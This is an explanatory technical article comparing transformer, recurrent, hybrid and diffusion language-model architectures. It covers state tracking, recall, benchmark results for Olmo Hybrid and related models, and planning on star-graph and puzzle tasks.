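*A*ₜ = *a*ₜ(*I* − *b*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ)

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing, and *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the token. Take *a*ₜ = *b*ₜ = 1 and the key *k* = (1, −1)/√2. Then

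*kk*ᵀ = ½ × [1 −1; −1 1]

*I* − *kk*ᵀ = ½ × [1 1; 1 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Applied to the pair (3, 7), this matrix gives (5, 5). It has averaged the two numbers, and nothing in the result shows which was larger. Grazzi and colleagues' change is to double *b*ₜ:

*I* − 2*kk*ᵀ = [1 0; 0 1] − [1 −1; −1 1] = [0 1; 1 0]

This matrix swaps two numbers, turning (3, 7) into (7, 3). It leaves (1, 1) as it is, so one eigenvalue is 1. It turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so the other is −1. A swap therefore keeps the sum of the two numbers and flips the sign of their difference. An eigenvalue between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference or remove it, but only a negative one can flip its sign.

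The key that swaps two of five variables has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in those two places and zeros elsewhere. With such keys, one layer can follow any series of two-variable swaps. Updates that rearrange more variables at once take several layers, according to *DeltaProduct* (2025). In practice *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ only approach 1, but a 16-bit format rounds them to exactly 1 when they are close enough.

The layer can do this without becoming slow to train because a chip can multiply the transition matrices in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, as the circuit did with the swaps. The number of layers stays fixed, but the number of steps inside each layer grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

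Because this change to the formula is so small, an architecture's name is a poor guide to what it can compute. Merrill and colleagues use the doubled version in Olmo Hybrid, but note that the other hybrid models Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

### A problem that needs both

A hybrid model has both attention and recurrent layers, so we would expect it to handle recall and state tracking as separate tasks. Merrill and colleagues proved that it can also solve a problem they call state-based recall, which neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve alone. The input is a list of *n* bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of *n* swaps of the pointers. The answer is the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. For example, a program might set *a* to 36 and *b* to 23, run many lines of swaps, and then read bits[a].

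The theorem gives two ways for a hybrid to solve the task, each needing only one switch between layer types. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps to find the final value of *a*, and attention can then look up the bit at that position. Alternatively, attention can first fetch the five bits the pointers refer to, and recurrent layers can then swap those bits.

A pure transformer fails at state-based recall because the problem includes state tracking. If it could solve the problem, someone could give it a list with a single 1 at the front and use its answers to track the swaps. This half of the proof depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. A pure recurrent network fails because, without the swaps, the problem is ordinary recall. This half assumes only that the network's memory grows much more slowly than the list.

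*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a related result for another lookup task, considering only memory. To solve the task with 90 percent probability, a pure transformer needs working memory proportional to the input length. A pure recurrent network needs a state that grows slightly faster than the number of items it must remember.

Merrill and colleagues also considered models that get blank tokens after the input, which give them more room to compute. With enough blanks, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, while a transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. One problem in NC1 is working out whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. It is not known whether a hybrid could do this without the blanks, or whether switching between layer types more than once lets it solve more problems.

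### Tests on small trained networks

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training small four-layer networks on short programs like those above. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Each score is the percentage of correct final answers on 256 new programs. The last column is for the same hybrid without negative eigenvalues:

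| Task | Length | Transformer | Linear recurrent | Hybrid | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 4 swaps | 51.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking | 64 swaps | 19.9 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 |
| State tracking | 128 swaps | 23.0 | 100 | 100 | 36.3 |
| Recall | 32 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 64 bits | 100 | 83.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 128 bits | 96.5 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 |
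| State-based recall | 4 swaps, 4 bits | 82.0 | 100 | 100 | 85.9 |
| State-based recall | 32 swaps, 32 bits | 73.8 | 100 | 100 | 68.8 |
| State-based recall | 128 swaps, 128 bits | 54.3 | 63.7 | 100 | 57.0 |

Guessing would score about 20 percent on state tracking, where there are five possible values, and 50 percent on the other two tasks. As the theory predicts, the transformer was good at recall and bad at tracking, the recurrent network was the reverse, and only the hybrid was good at all three tasks. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent network's tracking score at 128 swaps fell from 100 to 22.3 percent, but its recall hardly changed.

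The theory doesn't explain all the failures. Four layers could in principle apply four swaps one at a time, yet the transformer got only about half of the four-swap programs right. Its training had moved from eight swaps to 64, so it may never have learned a method that worked even for short programs. The counting limit can't explain the recurrent network's trouble with 64 bits either. Each of its layers has four heads with 64-number keys, which gives it a memory of at least 16,000 numbers. Interference may be part of the reason, since each head can keep at most 64 keys fully separate.

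The scores also come from each architecture's best run. Merrill and colleagues tried up to ten training settings per model for recall and for state tracking, and four settings with five random starts each for state-based recall. They then reported the run that did best at the hardest length. State-based recall was especially sensitive to these choices, and all three architectures failed to learn it at one common learning rate (the size of each training step). A developer who trained a hybrid once might well get less than 100 percent.

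### What chain of thought adds

The limits on transformers described so far all apply to a single pass. A model that writes a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In the five-variable example, the model can write out the current values after each swap. Each pass then needs to apply only one swap to the latest values, which a few layers can do.

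How much this helps depends on how many steps the model can write. The table combines results from Kolaitis and Sengupta with one from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The input has length *n*:

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five variables, but nothing that needs more than about *n*² time |
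| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Ten written steps therefore don't really help with a 1,000-swap program if the conjecture is true, but one step per swap is enough. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can in principle perform any computation.

The extra steps take time. If writing out the variables takes ten tokens, 1,000 swaps take 10,000 tokens. At the 41.7 milliseconds per token that Zhu and colleagues measured for a 14-billion-weight model on an NVIDIA H100, that is about seven minutes. A recurrent network with negative eigenvalues would have the answer as soon as it finished reading the program. Errors also accumulate. If each written step is correct 99.9 percent of the time and the transformer never corrects its mistakes, it completes all 1,000 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time.

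Chain of thought doesn't remove the recurrent network's limit on recall. Once the network has read the list, everything it writes depends on its memory and the question. Two lists that leave the memory in the same state will lead to the same chain of thought, or to the same probabilities if the network samples its tokens. To tell them apart, the network would need more memory, a second reading of the list, or the question beforehand. A transformer can make up for its own limit with more time, so the two limits are quite different in practice.

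A transformer can also take more steps without writing anything, by running its layers repeatedly on their own output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that such looped models can do at least as much as chain of thought with the same number of steps, and more when that number is only logarithmic. Each repeat works on all positions at once, so a looped model could combine 1,024 swaps in pairs and finish in about ten repeats, whereas a chain of thought adds one token at a time.

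### What a network can represent and what training finds

If a network provably can't represent a solution, no amount of training will produce one. Proving that it can represent a solution is much weaker evidence about a trained model, because training adjusts the weights gradually and may not reach that solution. Grazzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned shortcuts for simpler kinds of state tracking. The shortcuts worked at the lengths used in training but did poorly on longer inputs.

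In their parity experiment, the training results matched the theory. They trained simple linear recurrent networks on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. With eigenvalues from 0 to 1, the networks did no better than guessing. With eigenvalues from −1 to 1, they got every answer right, so they had learned a method that worked on sequences much longer than those used in training.

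A short test can make two designs look almost equally good at state tracking when one is much worse on longer sequences. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, the hybrid without negative eigenvalues was trained on up to 64 swaps. At that length it scored 96.1 percent, close to the full hybrid's 100 percent. At 128 swaps it scored 36.3 percent, while the full hybrid still scored 100 percent.

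## Do coding, recall and general knowledge depend on the architecture in practice?

Coding and general knowledge depend only slightly on the architecture. Transformers and hybrids of the same size, trained on similar data, usually score within a few points of each other on tests of both. Recall depends on it more. Models with no attention layers are much worse than transformers at finding exact items in a long input, but a hybrid with a few attention layers can match or beat a transformer.

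### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The closest large-scale comparison is between Olmo Hybrid 7B and Olmo 3 7B, a transformer from the same institute. Both use full attention in every fourth layer. In the other layers, Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet and Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. The comparison is therefore between two substitutes for full attention that need less compute, and a transformer with full attention in every layer might do better on long inputs than Olmo 3.

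Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, as many as Olmo 3, but the models differ in other ways. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion weights to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. They trained it with a different learning-rate schedule and an improved data mix made for the larger Olmo 3 32B. In mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, they doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs. The data mix is the most worrying difference, because better data alone could raise scores. However, early experiments with the original mix showed similar trends, so the data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

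Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, the general knowledge test, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. It reached the same prediction error on web text with 35 percent fewer. The table gives scores in percent after each stage of training, with Olmo 3 first and Olmo Hybrid second:

| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Long-input training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
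| Code | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 / 75.5 | 78.2 / 81.3 | 78.2 / 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 / 66.8 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 72.5 / 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (harder general knowledge) | 31.2 / 35.7 | 36.6 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 41.7 |

The hybrid kept a lead of 2 to 7 points on the multiple-choice tests through all three stages. Its lead in mathematics shrank to half a point, which could easily be chance because each model was pretrained only once.

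The hybrid also did better at finding information in long inputs, as measured by the RULER test. The team prepared it for long inputs with two methods. YaRN, which Olmo 3 also used, stretches the model's encoding of token positions to cover longer texts, while DroPE removes that encoding.

| Input length (tokens) | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
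| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scores 6 points higher than Olmo 3 when both use the same method. Switching the hybrid to DroPE adds another 8.1 points, but there is no score for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the full 14.1-point gap reflects changes in both architecture and method. The scores are also uncertain by a few points, because another table in the same paper lists Olmo 3 at 67.8 on this test.

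Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens, probably because Olmo 3's sliding windows cover the whole input at that length, so every layer can look up any token exactly, while only a quarter of the hybrid's layers can. The hybrid also scored lower on two tests of answering questions about a given passage, with 67.4 against Olmo 3's 72.8 on CoQA and 92.1 against 93.6 on SQuAD.

### Code at different stages of training

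The transformer scored higher than the hybrid on code after pretraining, by 19.6 to 17.1, but the hybrid was ahead after mid-training, by 32.9 to 32.1. Mid-training raised the transformer's score by 12.5 points and the hybrid's by 15.8, so the choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of layers.

After long-input training, the hybrid led the transformer by only 1.5 points on the average of seven coding tests, and about two-thirds of that lead came from one test, MBPP, where it scored 50.3 to the transformer's 43.6. Both models scored 49.0 on HumanEval, and the transformer led by 17.7 to 16.8 on LBPP, a test that the developers had set aside.

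Merrill and colleagues then put the hybrid through part of Olmo 3's post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learned from examples with long chains of thought, then from examples that give the answer directly, and finally from pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 is again first:

| Test | Chain-of-thought examples | Direct answers | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
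| MMLU | 74.9 / 80.5 | 67.1 / 71.9 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| HumanEvalPlus (code) | 88.2 / 86.3 | 69.8 / 69.2 | 72.9 / 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 / 65.5 | 20.0 / 21.3 | 18.8 / 22.0 |
| MATH | 94.4 / 93.8 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 72.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 / 66.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.5 / 10.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 57.3 |

The lead in coding changed again, from the transformer on both tests after the chain-of-thought examples to the hybrid on both after the preference pairs. One checkpoint therefore can't show that coding ability depends on the architecture. On LiveCodeBench, each model also scored more than 40 points higher after the chain-of-thought stage than after the next one, while the architectures never differed by more than about 3 points.

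After the last training stage, the hybrid still led in general knowledge but trailed in reasoning, by 12 points on BBH and 13.4 on AIME 2024. Chance could explain part of the AIME gap because the test is so short, but it is less likely to explain the BBH gap because BBH has many more questions. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the post-training data, which was chosen for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well.

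Serving software may also be partly responsible. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the team switched off two of vLLM's speed optimizations. One of these, compilation, slightly changes how the chip rounds numbers. The team thinks that small errors build up from token to token because a recurrent layer keeps updating the same memory. Storing that memory in FP32 restored similar scores with compilation on. If this explanation is right, a hybrid may be more sensitive than a transformer to a change of chip or number format, and a test meant to measure the architecture can end up measuring the software instead.

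### Why the hybrid learned from fewer tokens

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, on identical data with the same training settings. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to mathematics, coding and general questions, in bits per byte of text. Lower is better:

| Architecture, 1 billion weights | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
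| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.698 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer, but the Mamba-2 hybrid did not, so adding recurrent layers doesn't in itself improve a model. The models differ somewhat in their actual number of weights, so small gaps between them are weak evidence about architecture.

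To estimate how the architectures would compare at larger sizes, the team fitted a standard formula for a model's prediction error, *L*, on ordinary text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants fitted to the results. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, *B* was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same error, because (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. The full formula gives 1.7 times for models with 7 billion weights. In the actual training run, the transformer needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same error on web text.

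On this evidence, the architecture mainly affects how much training a model needs to reach a given level of knowledge, rather than whether it can get there. The transformer eventually reached the same MMLU score.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation. In their model of learning, text contains many small tasks, and a network learns each one after seeing enough examples. When the architecture can't represent the general solution to a task, the network has to memorize many separate cases, which takes more examples.

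Their own experiment counts against part of this explanation. Negative eigenvalues allowed small Gated DeltaNet networks to track variables through long programs, but the hybrid without them did about as well on these tests (0.667 against 0.669). The advantage may have another cause, such as more stable training. Sudden jumps in the size of training updates became more frequent in Olmo 3, while Olmo Hybrid had fewer jumps and no upward trend.

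### Recall in small models

The architectures differ more clearly when a task isolates recall. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, Mamba models and hybrids, each with 150 to 160 million weights, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model read a sequence of up to 100 tokens, followed by a pair of tokens that had appeared in it. The model then had to write the three tokens that came after that pair in the sequence.

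Hybrids needed the fewest examples to reach 95 percent accuracy on this task, about a tenth as many as the Mamba models. Transformers with the usual encoding of token positions fell in between. Transformers without it learned as slowly as Mamba, so this detail mattered about as much as the choice of architecture. The hybrids also performed best on longer inputs. After training on at most 100 tokens, they stayed nearly perfect on inputs up to about ten times as long. However, the hybrids in this test had the most attention layers of any the team tried.

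The models also differed in which answer they gave when several were correct. In this test, the same pair appeared in several places, followed by different tokens each time. When the question came before the sequence, Mamba-2 chose the last occurrence more than 80 percent of the time. Transformers and hybrids with alternating layers chose each occurrence about equally often.

The second task needed two steps. The model saw 200 tokens, followed by a repeat of one of them. It had to find that token among the 200 and then output its position, using a separate token for each position. Transformers now did best, reaching 95 percent accuracy after about 7 million examples. Hybrids needed about 12 million, and no Mamba model reached that accuracy within 20 million.

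Pantazopoulos and colleagues found a possible reason in how the models represent and learn positions. Models with Mamba layers stored the tokens for neighbouring positions close together, in a spiral, and learned the beginning and end of the sequence before the middle. Transformers developed no such order and learned all the positions at about the same time. The team thinks that building this order slows the hybrids down. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in large models trained on ordinary text. Still, the two tasks show that a hybrid can be the best design for one kind of recall and not for another.

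### Why Mamba misses items it has room to store

A recurrent network can't store an arbitrarily long list, but Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, showed that Mamba also fails at recall when it has more than enough memory. They told the model whose number to look for before giving it a phonebook, so it only had to remember one ten-digit number. Each layer of the models they tested can hold about a million values, but accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew.

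Researchers tested two Mamba-2 models, one with 8 billion weights from NVIDIA and one with 7.3 billion from Mistral, on 500 phonebooks of each length. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The word added at most two tokens and did not change how much the model had to remember.

The fault lies in how Mamba decides what to store. A simplified form of its memory update is

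*h*ₜ = exp(Δₜ*A*) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

where *h* is the memory, *x*ₜ represents the current token, and *A* is negative. The gate Δₜ controls the balance between old and new. A large value erases much of the memory and writes the new token strongly, while a value near zero leaves the memory almost as it was. Each layer computes the gate from its representation of the current token alone. The gate can therefore open for the right phone number only if earlier layers have already marked that number as relevant.

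To test this, Yarden and colleagues ran each phonebook with and without the word "target" and copied the gate values for the ten digits from one run to the other. Copying them from the marked version to the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and the reverse lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the gates on the ten digits by a large enough factor made accuracy nearly perfect, and shrinking them brought it close to zero.

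With the word "target", a simple classifier could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates responded several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already run.

Better training or a gate that can draw on more context might therefore correct part of Mamba's weakness, but neither would remove the limit on memory size. Attention layers avoid both problems because they can go back to the original tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests that in hybrids, the recurrent layers help determine what to retrieve and the attention layers retrieve it.

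### The architectures of current models

Developers haven't settled on one design. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of models whose designs are public, includes both hybrids and attention-only models among the largest releases of 2026. The last column gives the memory that attention needs for each token of input:

| Model | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Memory per token (KiB) |
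|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November | 69 | 24 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August | 34 | 11 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | August | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | November | 0 | 78 | 93 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | November | 0 | 78 | 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | June | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 | April | 0 | 61 | 9.6 |

Few of the attention-only models attend to the whole input in every layer. Hy4, for example, picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens and attends only to those. DeepSeek V4 compresses its record of earlier tokens so much that it needs less memory per token than any hybrid in the table. GLM-5.4 runs its middle 28 layers twice, which adds computation steps without using recurrent layers to carry memory from one token to the next.

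Developers who adopted hybrids reported savings and, in some cases, better scores. *Kimi Linear* compares Moonshot's hybrid with an attention-only model and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, all trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot's hybrid scored highest, with 51.0 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. The company later used the same kind of recurrent layer in Kimi K3, which finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best closed models of its time. The recurrent layers' contribution is harder to determine because Moonshot, which credits K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, attributes this to several changes made together (hfviewer, 2026).

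Other companies have gone back to attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 had nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, which cut memory use on long inputs by more than 70 percent, according to Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs*. Its successor, Granite 4.1 30B, uses attention in all 64 layers, and Raschka attributes its improvements in tool calling and following instructions to post-training. MiniMax built MiniMax-01 around a linear form of attention but used no linear attention in M3. A developer may also want a model that is simpler to train or serve, so these decisions don't show that the hybrids were less capable. Hybrids can be harder to serve. With compilation switched off to keep its answers accurate, the Allen Institute's Olmo Hybrid at first generated text at about half to nine-tenths of Olmo 3's speed, although later changes to vLLM recovered much of the loss.

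### Training data and compute

Among released models of similar size, training seems to explain more of the difference in scores than architecture does. Merrill and colleagues ran the same tests on several of them, before post-training:

| Model | Design | Training tokens (trillions) | Mathematics | Code | Science and technology | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Transformer | 6 | 54.6 | 30.9 | 66.2 | 37.2 |
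| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Hybrid | 6 | 55.1 | 32.4 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Transformer | 36 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| Falcon H1 7B | Hybrid | 12 | 65.7 | 45.3 | 75.7 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Hybrid | 15 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 72.4 | 44.4 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | Recurrent | 6 | 33.7 | 14.6 | 64.2 | 24.5 |

Olmo Hybrid beats Olmo 3 by 0.5 to 4.5 points in these columns. Qwen3, also a transformer, beats Olmo 3 by 12.5 to 15.3 points after nearly seven times as much training computation. Falcon H1 outscores Nemotron-H in every column despite training on fewer tokens, so the amount of data can't explain every difference. Falcon H1's data may have been better, but its layers are also arranged differently, with attention and Mamba-2 side by side in each one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data quality from that of architecture.

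Falcon Mamba's low coding score on HumanEval is especially weak evidence about its architecture. The model scored 0.1 percent on that test but 37.5 percent on MBPP, although both ask for short Python programs. A model that solves more than a third of MBPP should solve some of HumanEval, so the near-zero score probably reflects the format of its answers. Kimi Linear, a hybrid, has a similar gap, with 72.4 percent on HumanEval but 1.1 percent on a version of the test in other programming languages.

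Developers often improve coding without changing the architecture. Raschka's catalogue includes a coding-focused successor to Kimi K2.6 that has the same text architecture. It also includes a small reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-Coder whose gains came mainly from post-training.

Training can also matter more than architecture in long-input retrieval, as long as the model has some attention layers. At 32,000 tokens on RULER, Qwen3 8B scored 90.1 percent, ahead of Olmo Hybrid at 86.4 and Olmo 3 at 78.3. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, scored 4.7. Too little training on long texts may explain some of that gap, but Falcon Mamba was already far behind at 4,000 tokens, where it scored 68.2 percent and Olmo 3 scored 94.9.

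## Does planning depend on writing text from left to right?

A model that writes from left to right can learn to plan ahead, but on some puzzles it needs far more training examples than a diffusion language model, which can fill in its answer in any order. On ordinary mathematics and coding problems, being able to write in any order helps much less, and it can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts.

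### How a diffusion language model fills in text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right. Such a model gives a text of *n* tokens the probability

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Any distribution over texts can take this form, so writing from left to right doesn't rule out any answer in principle. But the model has to choose each token before it has written the ones that follow.

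A diffusion language model such as LLaDA starts with the question and a row of masks, often 256 of them. On each pass, the network predicts a token for every masked position, using the visible text on both sides. The software keeps the most confident prediction or predictions, leaves the other positions masked, and runs the network again. If it always filled in the leftmost mask instead, the model would be writing autoregressively. Many systems divide the answer into blocks of about 32 tokens and finish one block before starting the next, so the order can vary only within a block.

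To train the network, developers take a finished text, pick a random number *t* between 0 and 1, and mask each token with probability *t*. They then adjust the weights to reduce the average of

*L* = −(1/*t*) Σₖ log *p*(*x*ₖ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by *t* stops heavily masked texts, which have more terms in the sum, from dominating. The network therefore learns to predict a token from what comes after it as well as from what comes before.

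Filling in several tokens per pass saves time but can cause conflicts, because the model predicts each one independently of the others. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might write "New Angeles".

Both kinds of model are usually transformers. They differ in training and in which tokens each position can attend to, as well as in writing order, so a difference in their scores may not be due to the order.

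### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple planning problem to test autoregressive models. Several separate paths lead away from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. For example:

- Connections: 9→2, 7→4, 1→8, 7→1, 4→9, 8→6
- Start: 7
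- Goal: 6
- Answer: 7, 1, 8, 6

The first step is the hard part. Two connections leave node 7, and neither shows which path ends at 6, so the model has to follow the paths to the end before it can choose. Reading backward from 6 is much easier because each step is a simple lookup. Only 8→6 leads to node 6, only 1→8 leads to 8, and only 7→1 leads to 1.

An autoregressive model could work out the path backward inside its layers and then write it forward. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 examples until the models got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than choosing a path at random, scoring about 50 percent with two paths and 20 percent with five.

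### Why ordinary training teaches a shortcut

In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of the correct answer given all the earlier correct tokens, a method called teacher forcing. In the example above, the model is given 7 and 1 when predicting 8, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 1. It can predict 6 in the same way. These lookups let it predict every step after the first without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

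Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first step, which provides very little guidance. To get that step right, the model has to combine several lookups, and an error in any one of them usually makes the answer wrong. If the model could try ten operations at each of five stages, there would be 100,000 combinations, and getting four stages right would be rewarded no more than getting none right.

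Several tests support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a trained model a random first step, it nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, even if the goal was elsewhere. When they trained models to write the path backward, even small models trained from scratch learned the task.

"Teacherless" training replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical placeholders, which removes the shortcut. In most cases the models couldn't fit the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. These models learned the end of the path first, although the answer still ran from start to goal. The original failure therefore came from the training objective, since the same kind of network could learn the forward path without the shortcut.

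### Matched models on star graphs

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) more directly compared the two ways of writing. They trained autoregressive and diffusion models with the same 12-layer transformer design and training settings. Each run used up to 50 million different examples.

With this much data, the autoregressive models learned most of the graphs almost perfectly, but only when training also required them to predict the list of connections, as in ordinary language model pretraining. Without this requirement, they failed even with 50 million examples, and it isn't clear why it helps so much. Trainin and colleagues note that earlier work, including *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had also shown that autoregressive models can solve the task.

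The diffusion models still needed far fewer examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. They filled in the path from the goal back to the start, although nobody had told them to. Three variants of the task show that this order explains the gap:

| Variant | What the models have to learn | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write the path backward | Simple lookups | About the same for both |
| Write only the first step | Looking ahead along the whole path | About the same for both |
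| Write the path forward, with the first step given | Simple lookups | About the same for both |

In the second variant, a diffusion model that couldn't write the rest of the path first was no better at looking ahead than an autoregressive one. Trainin and colleagues say the diffusion models had found an efficient shortcut and had not really learned to look ahead.

The models' progress during training fits this account. The diffusion models' accuracy jumped once, when they learned the lookups. The autoregressive models' accuracy jumped at the same point, stayed level for a long time, and then jumped again when they learned to look ahead. Larger autoregressive models reached the second jump sooner but still needed more examples than diffusion models. A Mamba model learned more smoothly than the autoregressive transformer but was also less efficient than the diffusion model.

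The advantage depends on the diffusion model filling in only a few nodes per pass and being free to fill them in any order. On paths of 20 nodes, it got 99.96 percent of the nodes right when it filled in one per pass and 99.57 percent with two. Accuracy fell to 75.6 percent with four and 35.6 percent with eight. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node answer into two blocks, the model had to finish the first block before it could write the goal, so it filled in that block from left to right. Real diffusion models usually write long answers in blocks too, which may remove much of the benefit.

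### Countdown, Sudoku and trip planning

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17, the player can compute 97 − 38 = 59, then 59 − 17 = 42, then 42 / 3 = 14. As in a star graph, it is hard to tell whether the first step is right without working out the later ones.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression: Discrete Diffusion for Complex Reasoning and Planning*, trained small models specifically for puzzles such as Countdown and Sudoku. Their diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of the Countdown problems and all the Sudokus, while an autoregressive model solved 45.8 percent of the Countdown problems and 20.7 percent of the Sudokus. When training the diffusion model, they also gave extra weight to tokens it predicted poorly, so the order in which the models generate text may not explain the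 whole gap.

Ye and colleagues tested a small autoregressive model on a path-finding task that couldn't be solved by reversing the answer. The model did barely better than guessing when it had to look more than one step ahead. Larger versions, with up to 1.5 billion weights, still failed at some look-ahead distances, but a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on the task, solved it at all of them. So a large pretrained model can overcome at least some of these difficulties while still writing from left to right.

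Trainin and colleagues also tested released models without training them on the puzzles. They compared two diffusion models, Dream-7B and DiffusionGemma (which is derived from Google's Gemma 4), with three autoregressive models, Gemma 4 itself, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Both diffusion models beat all three autoregressive models on 2,976 Countdown problems and 100 Sudokus, and DiffusionGemma did best.

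The third test had 1,600 trip-planning problems. The model had to arrange visits to three to ten cities, given the length of each stay and the available direct flights. Dream was competitive with the autoregressive models, but DiffusionGemma scored much lower than the others. Trainin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to answers that their marking software couldn't read, so the score is weak evidence of how well DiffusionGemma plans.

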